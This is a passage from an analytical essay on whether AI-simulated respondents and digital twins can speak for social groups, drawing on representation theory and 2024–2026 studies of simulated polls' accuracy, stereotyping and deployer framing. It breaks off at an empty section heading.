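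An accurate model best answers Phillips's argument about overlooked interests. If a transport committee has forgotten wheelchair users, a model that flags the height of the kerbs has done much of what a wheelchair user on the committee would have done. But the arguments about trust and ability to rule concern a relationship between people. Williams argues that Black Americans have good reason to distrust white representatives after a long history of betrayal, and that having Black representatives can at least partly overcome this distrust. A model that predicted exactly how much they distrusted the legislature would not have given them a reason to trust the legislature more.

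The hardest case is when a group's interests are unclear even to its members. Kay and colleagues use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term *hermeneutical injustice* for what happens when people can't make an experience understood because their society lacks the concepts for it. Transgender people have often been in this position. If a model accurately predicted the answers people gave while those concepts were missing, its predictions would lack them too. Members who meet to discuss their experience may come up with a new word for it and a new demand. A perfect model might in principle predict these too, but nobody could confirm the prediction until the members had held the discussion and come up with the word themselves.

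These arguments don't apply equally to every group. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Mansbridge answers the question in her title with a "contingent yes". Having members as representatives can compromise other values, and she thinks this is most worthwhile where there is mistrust, a history of subordination, or one of the other conditions in the table. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, she adds that people should put more effort into getting such representatives where the need is greater. Few of her concerns apply to a simulated panel of commuters commenting on a train timetable, but a simulated panel of refugees raises nearly all of them.

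Members can also represent their group badly. Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos to the detriment of gay and lesbian ones. She thought that anyone who represents many people will suppress some differences between them, so she didn't base legitimacy mainly on how similar representatives are to the people they represent. Her point weakens the claim that any member can speak for the group, but it is a reason to hear from more members.

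### The case against artificial participants

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examines proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with AI. The researchers started with eight prominent proposals and followed citations to find more, for a total of 13 papers and reports and three commercial products. Ten of the 16 favoured the idea, five were mixed and one was mainly critical. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting people from harm.

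The diversity argument conflicts most directly with the view that only members may speak for a group. A researcher whose survey reached few Black women could use a model to generate more answers in their name, and the data would look more inclusive even though no more Black women had taken part. Agnew and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that real participation redistributes power. Human participants can withhold information, leave a study, or report an unethical one to a regulator or a newspaper. When a model replaces them, some of these powers pass to the developer and others disappear.

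Agnew and colleagues separate this problem from practical ones, such as invented facts, that better models might solve. They believe substitution undermines the values of representation, inclusion and understanding, however good the model is. They seem right about inclusion, since a person who isn't there has no power over what happens. Their objection about representation is less clearly permanent, because they complain that the proposals include no way to correct a model that has drifted from people's views, and a deployer could add one.

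They use "understanding" to mean that researchers interpret a participant's answer partly by imagining themselves in the participant's place. Their example is an alien that wanders into a laboratory where people are comparing two website designs, nudges the mouse, and registers a two on a seven-point scale. Nobody could tell whether that rating expressed a preference. But a researcher who has checked a model against thousands of human answers has evidence about its output that nobody has about the alien's, even if the researcher can't imagine being the model.

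Some of the 16 proposals also have little to do with speaking for a group, because they use models to label text or check other models' answers. Agnew and colleagues don't rule out substitution altogether. They suggest that it could become more acceptable if the people concerned helped set the agenda, supervised their substitutes and could seek redress.

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) studied how experienced interviewers judged an artificial participant. Between March and June 2024, they recruited 19 researchers in the United States, most of them academics, who study people through long interviews, and asked each one to bring an anonymised transcript from a recent project. The researchers described a participant to GPT-4 Turbo, interviewed the model in that role for 30 to 45 minutes, and compared its answers with the human ones. Together they wrote 44 descriptions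 and held 179 exchanges.

The interviewers were sceptical at first, but the model's answers surprised them. One who had studied older adults found that its remarks about having no control over daily routines in care homes closely matched what his participants had said. Differences emerged as the conversations went on. Another interviewer had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers little information. Some drivers had told her she was wrong, but the model seldom challenged a question's premise. In a study of dementia care, an occupational therapist had first said that staff tried not to separate residents with dementia from the others. She admitted only on the fourth day that they often had to, whereas the model gave only the official version.

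Kapania and colleagues group the interviewers' complaints into six limitations. The answers lacked the concrete detail of lived experience, and it was unclear whose viewpoint they expressed. The method gave researchers too much control over whom they met, removed participants' consent and agency, and could erase communities' own perspectives. The interviewers also feared it would make their kind of research look easy to automate.

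That last fear gave them a professional stake in the result. They also knew they were talking to a model, so their judgement that it lacked depth didn't come from a blind comparison. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a developer could train a newer one to argue back or reveal things gradually.

The objection about consent applies however accurate the model is, and greater accuracy could make it stronger. One interviewer asked a gig worker about a sensitive practice and could tell that he knew more than he was willing to say. A perfect simulation of his knowledge would reveal what he chose to withhold. If the simulation also copied his reluctance, she would learn no more than she had from him, and he would still have no say in how she used the simulation.

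Kapania and colleagues explain what is wrong with such substitution using the term "surrogate effect", which they borrow from *Surrogate Humanity*, a 2019 book by Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora. The book argues that companies present robots and AI as substitutes that free humans from degrading work, while hiding the workers who keep the machines running. Kapania and colleagues think simulated participants similarly displace a community's own voices and hide both the people who label training data for low pay and those whose online posts trained the model. Workers who use a forum to discuss ways of resisting their employer, for example, may not expect a researcher to draw out their tactics through an invented persona.

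Hidden labour is an objection to almost any use of a language model, including correcting a letter, whereas displacement is an objection only to simulation, and only when there is someone to displace.

### When a non-member may speak

The boldest argument for letting only members speak for a group is that nobody else can understand what their lives are like. Salkin replies that strong versions of this claim would mean members couldn't explain their values and interests to outsiders. If any access to these required first-person experience, a refugee couldn't tell donors what refugees need. If she can explain it in words, then some of what she knows can also reach people through a written record, and perhaps through a model trained on one. Salkin's reply doesn't refute the weaker claim that members usually learn about their group's values and interests first and that somebody has to ask them.

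Salkin also observes that many of the arguments for choosing members were designed for legislatures and fit informal representatives less well. She thinks it may be permissible for a non-member to speak for a group when a member is unavailable or a bad choice, and the group would benefit from some representation or even need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five contexts in which she finds compelling, though not always decisive, reasons to allow this. She had human representatives in mind, and the case for an AI is stronger in some of these contexts than in others.

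A non-member has the clearest claim to speak for a group when the group's members ask it to. An association of deaf people, tired of answering the same questions from employers, might commission a model to answer them. The association's members would keep control over who speaks for them. But the request covers only what they asked for, and the association can't make it on behalf of every deaf person.

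Representing a group can put too much strain on its members, as when survivors of violence have to describe it to one official after another. An AI can answer the same question a thousand times, which gives it an advantage over a human ally. Some of the researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study thought simulation might spare people from reliving such experiences, but they also feared it would erase those experiences. It would be fairest for survivors to record what they want officials to know and decide whether a model may use that record to answer questions. A deployer who decides alone that a group is too vulnerable to consult excludes that group. Paying people properly, or sharing the work among more of them, might also reduce the burden.

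Sometimes a person can't speak without revealing a dangerous fact, such as being gay in a country that imprisons gay people. A composite persona doesn't show the police anyone's face, but a model built from a few people's testimony could still reveal who they are, as a digital twin can. A deployer would have to protect the records at least as carefully as a journalist protects sources. Having a trusted person read out members' anonymous statements may be safer, and the words would be the members' own.

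Members can't attend some meetings, perhaps because a government won't let them travel. A model they had briefed could answer questions there that they couldn't have anticipated in a letter. But this is a weak excuse for using a model if the people who want to consult it are the ones keeping members out. For example, a council that has closed its meeting to tenants could let them in instead. Even when someone else is keeping members out, phoning them would usually be better than simulating them.

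An audience may be prejudiced enough to believe an outsider over a member. Some officials might take a neat summary from an AI more seriously than an angry tenant, so using one could win the tenants a concession. But it would also reinforce the officials' habit of ignoring tenants, which was Alcoff's worry about respected outsiders. Kay and colleagues warn that people may trust a model's output over the experience of marginalised people because the output seems objective. A human ally who is given a hearing can insist that the officials hear from the tenants directly. A deployer could instruct a model to do the same, but would then have little reason to let it speak as a tenant.

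One of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees suggested a further use, which was to develop defences against hate groups by simulating members she didn't feel safe meeting. Salkin's contexts don't include danger to the researcher, but this use doesn't need to fall under one of them, because people would use the simulation to predict a hate group's behaviour, not to represent the group.

### People who cannot speak at all

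If only members could speak for a group, people who don't exist yet would have no representative. The objection to an AI is weakest in this case, because future people can't come to a meeting today. Using a model therefore can't deprive them of a seat, spare them a burden or override their refusal. A human advocate for them wouldn't be a member either. Alcoff allows that someone may speak as an advocate or messenger for a person who can't speak for herself, and member representatives are unavailable in Salkin's sense.

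But nobody can check the model's statements on behalf of people born in 2150, because those people can't react before the decision that affects them is made. Babies and animals can't speak either, but their advocates can discover a misjudgment when a baby cries or an animal refuses a new food or avoids a new enclosure.

A model's training makes this worse. Agnew and colleagues use the term "value lock-in" for a model's tendency to keep the attitudes of the period its training text came from. They point out that a model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' concerns about privacy shifted after March of that year. Developers can correct for such a shift by adding newer text, but no text from 2150 exists yet. Researchers could partly test whether a model can speak for later generations by training one only on writing from before 1950, asking it to speak for people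 in 2000, and comparing its answers with surveys from that year. A close match would be encouraging, though people may not change over the coming century in the way they did over the last one.

Some claims about future people need much less guesswork than others. Future people will need clean water whatever they believe, so a model's objection to storing leaky waste above an aquifer involves relatively little guesswork. A claim that they would accept the risk in return for cheap energy is the model's invention, and a different prompt might have produced the opposite claim. The model doesn't need to pretend to be a person from 2150 to make the first kind of claim. A named official could present the aquifer argument as their own and answer questions about it.

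## How accurate simulated groups are, and when they are stereotypes

Several research teams have measured how accurate simulated groups are by asking real and simulated people the same questions. The digital twins that Pew Research Center tested were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

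### Stereotypes as errors of structure

A simulated poll can have both of these faults and still report the right overall percentage. Suppose a pollster asks two groups of equal size about a policy, and finds that 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B support it. A simulation of the same poll gives 85 and 15 per cent. Overall support is 50 per cent in both, so a client who saw only that figure would not notice the error.

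A simulation stereotypes a group when it exaggerates how much the group's opinions differ from those of other groups, leaves out the variety of opinion within the group, or gives outsiders' descriptions of members instead of what members would say about themselves.

Variance, a measure of how much answers differ, shows how large the error is. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. For the two groups combined, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 both in reality and in the simulation. To find how much of this variance comes from the difference between the groups, we square the distance between each group's average and the overall average, then average the two squares. In reality the distance is 0.1, which gives 0.01, or 4 per cent of the total. In the simulation the distance is 0.35, which gives 0.1225, or 49 per cent.

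The table adds a second simulation with the opposite fault, which makes the groups look almost the same.

| | Reality | Exaggerated simulation | Compressed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 60% | 85% | 52% |
| Support in group B | 40% | 15% | 48% |
| Overall support | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Variance explained by group | 4% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Chance that two random members of group A disagree | 48% | 26% | 50% |

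The total variance is the same in every column, so a simulation that increases the difference between the groups must reduce the differences within them. On a yes-or-no question with the right overall result, exaggerating the gap and flattening the groups are therefore the same mistake. On a scale with more than two answers, a model can flatten the groups without widening the gap, for example by having everyone in both groups "somewhat agree".

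The compressed simulation can misrepresent a group badly even though it doesn't stereotype anyone. If officials consult group A because its circumstances are unusual, an answer that anyone could have given wouldn't serve that purpose.

The exaggerated simulation would get full marks under the rule that Albrecht's team used to mark Amina's answers, because most of group A does support the policy and most of group B does oppose it. To detect a stereotype, deployers have to compare the whole spread of simulated and real answers within each group.

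### When identity explains too much

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares simulated survey answers with real ones. The study gave four models the profiles of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, or the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries in the study's data. The models then answered the same questions as those people. In the American survey, people's political views explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, compared with up to about 67 per cent in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in the real answers and 60 to 69 per cent in the simulated ones.

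Those are the most extreme cases. Across the American questions, the median excess was between about 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the form of the prompt. Some of that may be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys, but each model answered for only about 100 people per question. In a sample that small, group averages will differ somewhat by chance. With seven groups and 100 people, chance alone would explain about 6 per cent of the variance on average, even if group membership made no difference to anyone's answer, so it couldn't explain 67 per cent.

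The researchers also looked at what would happen if a marketing or policy team used the simulations to choose which group to target. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times as large as the real ones, though small samples would also tend to widen gaps. The team would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones, and would sometimes have found a division that didn't exist. On the World Values Survey, up to 41 per cent of comparisons showed a simulated gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less.

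The same models were much better at describing the public as a whole. When the prompt asked for the probability of each answer, their overall results for the American questions came very close to the real distribution. A deployer who checked only those results would reasonably have trusted the simulation and been misled about almost every group in it.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic profile. The table predicted 58.9 per cent of the individual American answers correctly, and the best model matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table got about 39 per cent right and the models between 17 and 28 per cent. The comparison is demanding because nobody can build such a table until a survey has asked the question, and deployers usually want a simulation for questions that no survey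 has asked. If a survey has already asked the question, though, they would do better to use the table.

### Groups pulled towards the middle

Verasight found the opposite fault. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations fail, but it describes its methods in detail and credits the simulations with some successes. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe four experiments. In the last one, they tried to build the best synthetic poll they could.

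They began with the census records of 1,000 real American adults, which gave each simulated respondent an age, a race, an income and a place to live. Because census records don't cover politics, they used about 15,000 of the company's own interviews to build statistical models that predicted each respondent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated from each profile how likely that person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions.

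The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The error was only 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, which is about the usual difference between two real polls of 1,000 people. But pollsters had already asked those questions thousands of times, so the model had many results to learn from. The error was 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training.

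The errors were larger for Democrats (13.8 points), Republicans (11.7) and independents (10.4) than for the public as a whole. Simulated Republicans weren't conservative enough and simulated Democrats weren't liberal enough, so their errors partly cancelled out in the national figure. Morris and colleagues found no such shift towards the middle for Black voters, young people or college graduates.

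Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, Verasight tested its method by using a GPT-6 model to forecast 14 Senate races, whose results could not have been in the model's training data. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that the forecasts missed the gap between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.) The simulation picked the winner in nine races and the polls in ten. With so few races, this is weak evidence that polls are better at forecasting winners, and neither method did very well.

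Differences between groups of simulated voters usually ran in the same direction as in a large poll of real voters, but were smaller. The simulations were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These people have no strong tie to a party, so a model that relies on party loyalty has little basis for predicting their answers.

### Groups that fare worse than others

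A deployer who knows nothing about how groups differ can always give each group the average answer for the whole public. In the example of groups A and B, this would be wrong by 10 points for each group, while the exaggerated simulation is wrong by 25. If a simulation gets the overall result right, it beats the average only when the gap it shows is in the right direction and less than twice the real size. The simulated gaps that Chen and colleagues found were typically more than twice the real size.

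*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) applied this test to three leading models, using ten surveys from the United States and Canada on subjects including health, crime and education. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey average would have been. Officials would therefore have come closer to most groups' views by using that average for every group. This result weakens the claim that a simulation has standing to speak for a group because it resembles that group.

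Models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and seldom identified which groups differed most. Ratto also found that two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. A deployer who switched models might therefore mistake the difference between models for a change in the group's opinion.

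Ratto's results partly conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models flattened differences in attitudes (most sharply for religion and ethnic origin) but not in circumstances. On some questions, Ratto's models also erased differences in circumstances, including people's access to services. This may be because some circumstances are easier to infer than others. A model can reasonably guess someone's savings from their income, but it can't tell from a profile whether a clinic turned them away, and people who were turned away may not have written about it anywhere.

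Groups with unusual combinations of characteristics are even harder to simulate. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models on 30 policy questions from a 2021 American survey with more than 17,000 respondents. The models relied heavily on the party named in each profile, whatever the issue, and were much less accurate for rare groups such as Black Republicans. A model that answers mainly from the party label will give a Black Republican the views typical of Republicans, most of whom are white.

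Shor and colleagues point out that companies and researchers have promoted simulation as a way to reach people whom pollsters rarely reach. Simulation seems to work worst for these people, and its errors about them are also harder to detect. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, an ordinary poll of 1,000 people will include about ten of its members, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way on their answers. A deployer could simulate 10,000 members of that group and report a result to the nearest tenth of a point, but would have almost nothing to check it against.

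A high accuracy score can also hide how little a model knows about a group. If 90 per cent of people support a policy, a model that always predicts support will be right 90 per cent of the time. Shor and colleagues therefore also calculated the proportionate reduction in error:

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

Here E₁ is the number of mistakes from always predicting the majority view, and E₂ is the number the model makes. The model that always predicts support scores zero. One that got half of the dissenters right without making any new mistakes would score 0.5, although its accuracy would rise only from 90 to 95 per cent. The second measure is therefore a better test of whether a simulation includes a group's minority, because predicting the minority correctly raises the first very little.

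Comparing the errors for different groups shows whether a simulation represents some groups more accurately than others. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, the error for Democrats was about 1.3 times the error for independents. A ratio of 1 would mean the errors were equal, but both could still be large, so the ratio is of little use without the size of the errors.

### What 85 per cent accuracy means

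The best-known result in favour of simulation comes from digital twins that Park and colleagues built in 2024 from interviews with more than 1,000 people. The twins scored 85 per cent for accuracy on the General Social Survey. People who take the same survey twice don't always repeat themselves, so the researchers calculated this score by dividing each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a woman repeats 80 per cent of her answers two weeks later, and her twin matches 68 per cent of her original answers, the twin scores 85 per cent.

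The adjustment is fair because a twin can't be expected to predict a woman better than she predicts herself. But the score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a much cruder method would do.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons for a different set of twins in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (later retitled *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*). To create each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to 500 earlier questions about personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

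The twins were 74.8 per cent accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that is one point out earns 83 per cent. Random answers were 62.9 per cent accurate on the same measure. The people themselves were 81.7 per cent consistent on earlier questions. Dividing accuracy by consistency, the method that produced Park and colleagues' 85 per cent, would give the twins about 92 per cent and random answers 77 per cent. A score in the eighties or nineties can therefore be much less impressive than it sounds. But we can't infer from these figures how well random answers would have done against the interview-based twins, which took a different test with a different measure of accuracy.

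A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person was about as accurate as one given all 500 answers, but the extra answers helped the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues measured this with a correlation, which is high when people who score above average on a question have simulated twins who do too. On one question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographic facts alone to 0.56 with the full profile, while accuracy hardly changed. Across all the outcomes, though, the average correlation was only about 0.2.

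To speak about a group, an AI has to get both the average answer and the spread of answers right. The extra detail did not improve the twins' estimates of the average, which Peng and colleagues calculate were roughly as good as asking ten people. The detail did increase the spread, but the twins' answers still varied less than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. So even a panel of twins, each built from hours of a real person's own answers, can understate how much people in the group differ.

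The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. They were weakest on political questions, which is a problem for using them in consultations.

### Whose description of the group

A simulation could match the percentage of a group that holds each opinion and still have members give reasons that no real member would give. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested for this with four models, 3,200 human participants and 16 demographic identities. They asked some participants to answer questions as members of their own group and others to imagine how a member of that group would answer, then compared both sets of answers with the models'. For some groups, the models' answers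 were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

The researchers call this misportrayal and trace it to how models learn. Most text on the internet doesn't indicate its author's race, sex or disability. When a text does mention blindness, for example, the author may well be sighted. A model that learns which words go with "blind" therefore learns partly from blind people and partly from what others have written about them, and it can't reliably separate the two. When the model is prompted to answer as a blind woman, its answer may reflect either.

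They also trace flattening to training, because training rewards a model for producing likely text, and the views of a minority within a group are by definition less likely. This explanation seems incomplete. If 60 per cent of a group's writers support a policy and 40 per cent oppose it, the model scores best in basic training by giving support a probability of 60 per cent, so that stage does not favour dropping the minority view. The loss may come later, when developers train the model to give answers users prefer, or when a deployer asks for one answer and the model gives the likeliest. It may also come from the training text, if the minority publishes less.

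The third harm the researchers describe is essentialising, which means treating an identity as if it determines what a person thinks. This can begin with the deployer's prompt. Asking a model to answer "as a Black woman" about a bus timetable suggests that being a Black woman is relevant to the answer, and the model may answer as if it were. The researchers suggest replacing such labels with other information, such as a name, and allowing more randomness in the answers. They found that such changes reduced the problems but did not remove them.

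Another check looks for effects of identity that real people don't show. A researcher changes one fact in a profile, such as religion, and asks the same question again. If the answer changes more than religion could explain among real respondents, the excess comes from the model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) made such changes and found that models reacted to every demographic fact they received, sometimes without any support from human data. The simulated answers were also too coherent and covered too narrow a range. Real people often hold views that conflict, such as wanting both lower taxes and higher public spending. Someone who reads only the simulated answers may conclude that a group has a consistent ideology when most of its members have never thought about the questions together.

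The same work describes how this could mislead a company that uses simulated applicants to test a hiring tool for bias. Any differences between the groups may come from the simulation rather than from the people it is supposed to represent, so the company could certify a biased tool as fair.

### Why some systems exaggerate and others compress

Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while Verasight's simulated partisans were too moderate. Pew and Verasight were both trying to reproduce American opinion in the same year. Their results probably differ more because of how they built the simulations than because of a disagreement about the facts.

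Asking a model for a single answer is one cause of exaggeration. If a model has correctly learned that 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B support a policy, but always gives the likelier answer, all of group A will say yes and all of group B will say no. Group membership will then explain 100 per cent of the variance. This could also make an answer look nearly universal. Asking for probabilities should help, and in Chen and colleagues' tests it made the overall results much more accurate, but it did not reliably reduce the exaggeration. With one model, the median excess on the World Values Survey fell from about 14 percentage points to 5, while with another, the excess on the American survey rose from 8 to 10.

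The profile is another likely cause. Chen and colleagues' American profiles contained seven facts, including party and political views. A real person's confidence in banks might depend on a refused mortgage or a helpful cashier, but the profiles included neither. Apart from randomness, any difference between two simulated people had to come from those seven facts. Political labels also have strong associations in written text, much of which comes from people who care more about politics than most voters do. This would explain the heavy reliance on party that Shor and colleagues found, although they didn't test where the associations came from.

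Compression can result from profiles with inconsistent traits. Morris and colleagues predicted each simulated person's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. Some of their Republicans may therefore have had a liberal ideology or a record of voting for the Democrats, combinations that are less common among real people. Suppose 90 per cent of real Republicans and 10 per cent of real Democrats support a policy. If a quarter of the simulated people in each party have profiles that lead the language model to answer like the other side, support will be 70 per cent among the Republicans and 30 per cent among the Democrats. The gap has halved, even though the language model has answered sensibly for every profile. If the parties are the same size, the national figure is still 50 per cent.

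This would also explain why the pull towards the middle affected parties but not Black voters or college graduates, which Morris and colleagues found paradoxical. Race and education came from real census records, so nobody had to guess them. Pew built its twins from members of its panel, so the facts in each profile belonged to the same person and no such mixing diluted the party differences. The explanation is only an inference, but Verasight could test it by giving the same model the profiles of real people whose party is known. If the simulated partisans were still too moderate, the model would be the cause.

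Construction can't be the whole explanation, because Ratto's models compressed differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. The amount of public argument about a topic may also matter. A model's training text contains a great deal about what Republicans and Democrats are supposed to think about immigration, and much less about how long poor people wait for a doctor. The model may exaggerate contrasts that are familiar from that text, and give much the same answer for everyone on topics the text barely covers.

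### Whether better models or data would help

Larger and newer models have not fixed either fault. Chen and colleagues tested models ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the stronger ones exaggerated at least as much as the smallest, perhaps because a more capable model follows the profile more consistently. Shor and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate, but that models were improving too slowly to suggest that the problems would solve themselves. Verasight's simulated voters were still too similar to one another when it used a GPT-6 model. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and some may do better, but being able to solve harder problems doesn't give a model the missing information about who holds which views.

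Simulating more people doesn't help much either. When Morris and colleagues increased their sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In an ordinary poll, a larger sample reduces the error from happening to interview unusual people. A simulation's error comes mostly from the model and the profiles, which stay the same however often the deployer runs it.

Adding facts to each profile has had mixed results. In one of Verasight's earlier experiments, adding voting records and an opinion about tariffs, along with using a newer model, improved the prediction of people's votes for Congress but made the estimate of Trump's approval worse. According to *synthetic respondents*, an online table of findings from this field, a 2026 study by Morocho and colleagues found that detailed profiles brought no consistent improvement overall and often made the results worse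 for under-represented groups. Changing the instructions can help more than adding facts. Morris and colleagues reduced their average error from about 8 points to 6.7 by having the model reason through the person's background before it answered.

Training on real survey answers is more promising. Suh and colleagues, whose work is included in the same table, found that it improved predictions of public opinion. It addresses the cause of the problem more directly because the answers show how much a group's members actually disagree. Chen and colleagues did not test models trained this way and limit their conclusions to simulations that rely on demographic prompts. But as Morris and colleagues point out, predicting opinion about a new event this way could require a new survey, and a deployer who has run that survey no longer needs the simulation to answer the same question.

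A deployer could instead correct the output. Suppose a system exaggerated the gap between two groups by a factor of 3.5 on questions with known answers, as in the example of 85 and 15 per cent. Dividing the simulated gap by 3.5 would recover the real figures of 60 and 40. This works only if the next question has the same distortion, and Ratto's results suggest that it often won't. On a topic where the system compresses the difference, the correction would nearly erase it. A deployer would need real answers to closely related questions, from enough members of each group to estimate each group's distortion separately.

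Correcting the percentages can't fix misportrayal, because the problem lies in the reasons and wording attributed to members. Interviews with members would help, if they agreed to take part. The interviews would have to include people who disagree with one another, and the deployer would still need to ask some members whether they recognised themselves in the result.

Future surveys may also become less reliable as a check on simulations. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that if people publish simulated answers as human data, developers may train later models on them, and researchers may compare those models with surveys that contain simulated answers. The exaggerated simulation of groups A and B would then look accurate, because the supposedly human figures would also have moved towards 85 and 15.

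## When the words are really the deployer's

Suppose the council that wants to demolish a housing estate asks its simulated tenants whether they would move if it paid their costs, and 60 per cent say yes, the same share as in a survey of the real tenants. It doesn't ask whether they would rather stay and have the roofs repaired, which 80 per cent of the real tenants would prefer. The council then reports that tenants support the move. That message is the council's, even though the simulation was accurate, because the council chose which question to ask.

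Ventriloquism means presenting words as the group's own when the deployer chose or shaped them. Accuracy tests can't detect it, because they compare simulated and real answers to the same question, and the deployer picked the question. The deployer also picks the profiles, the run to publish and the argument the result will support. A survey of real tenants can be just as slanted, but a real tenant can write "mend the roof" in the margin or complain to a newspaper.

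### A mandate from simulated Americans

In March 2026 Heartland Forward, a policy non-profit in Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve the US maternal death rate within five years. Its press release, Heartland Forward (2026), announced "A Clear National Mandate" and reported that 88 per cent of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. A note near the end explained that the company Aaru had used "simulation-based polling". The results summary, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), states that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data, and that this method avoids problems such as bias and tired respondents.

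According to the same summary, nearly 60 per cent of respondents "report" that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, but nobody had reported anything. A model can estimate how common complications are, and researchers could test that estimate against medical records.

Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), a news story from the day of the launch, didn't mention at first that Aaru simulates people. The editors later added a note. Twelve days later, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the 88 per cent as a finding about Americans, again without mentioning the simulation.

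The campaign may well have been right about public opinion. In July it commissioned a survey of 1,001 real voters, and Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77 per cent thought maternal health needed to improve, rising to 86 per cent after the pollster gave them information about it. The questions differed, so this doesn't confirm the 88 per cent, but it suggests broad support. But the "mandate" in March was the campaign's own claim, because the people it cited had not been asked. FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, makes the same distinction in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). It accepts that simulations may come close to real opinion but excludes them because a poll is a way of talking to people.

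### Naming the group and choosing the data

A deployer's influence begins with its choice of group. Aaru divided its simulated public into 15 segments by geography, race, gender, insurance status and education. The press release says that support "holds across political lines", but party isn't on that list and the release gives no figures by party. On the estate, the council might simulate "tenants" and leave out flat owners, who could lose more from demolition. To detect this influence, an outsider would need to know which groupings the deployer considered and rerun the simulation with different ones.

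W. Russell Neuman points out in *Justice After Identity* that a model's training text is nothing like a democratic sample, since affluent and well-connected people write and preserve more of it. A minority view with a strong written tradition may influence a model more than a common intuition that few people have put into words. A deployer can add missing voices, but it then has to decide whether to weight them by population, vulnerability or expertise, and Neuman thinks no answer is neutral. An outsider could test how the sources affect a model's answers by removing one kind at a time. If the avatar Amina's answers about food rations changed when the UN agencies' reports were removed from its collection, those reports had influenced the answers.

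### Writing the prompt

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, showed that small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers. They used data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, each of whom had chosen between two policy proposals 20 times. The researchers gave models from three families each person's profile and the same choices to make. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3 and 31.2 per cent of the models' choices.

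Some profiles gave the person's position on a left–right scale as a bare number. The researchers measured how each proposal divided left from right, then compared the real and simulated divisions. In Chile the correlation for one model was −0.44, so it tended to put left and right on the wrong sides. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to 0.41. A deployer could have used either prompt to publish an account of what divides Chileans, and the two accounts would have contradicted each other. The researchers tried the labels on only one model, after seeing its first results, so other models may be less sensitive.

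The labels changed between 20 and 28 per cent of the choices, depending on the country, but raised the model's agreement with the real individuals by only three or four percentage points. They also did not restore the variety of people's views. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed people on a map where those who made similar choices were close together. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the real variance. In Chile, the clearer labels reduced the simulated variance further.

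A simulation can show left and right disagreeing in the expected places yet leave out nearly all the variety among real people, including many who would object to an official's plan. An official who sees the expected disagreements may trust the simulation anyway, which makes it easier for a deployer to pass off its own views as the group's. Publishing the prompt would help outsiders detect its influence, because they could make changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the options, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

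### What the developer's training adds

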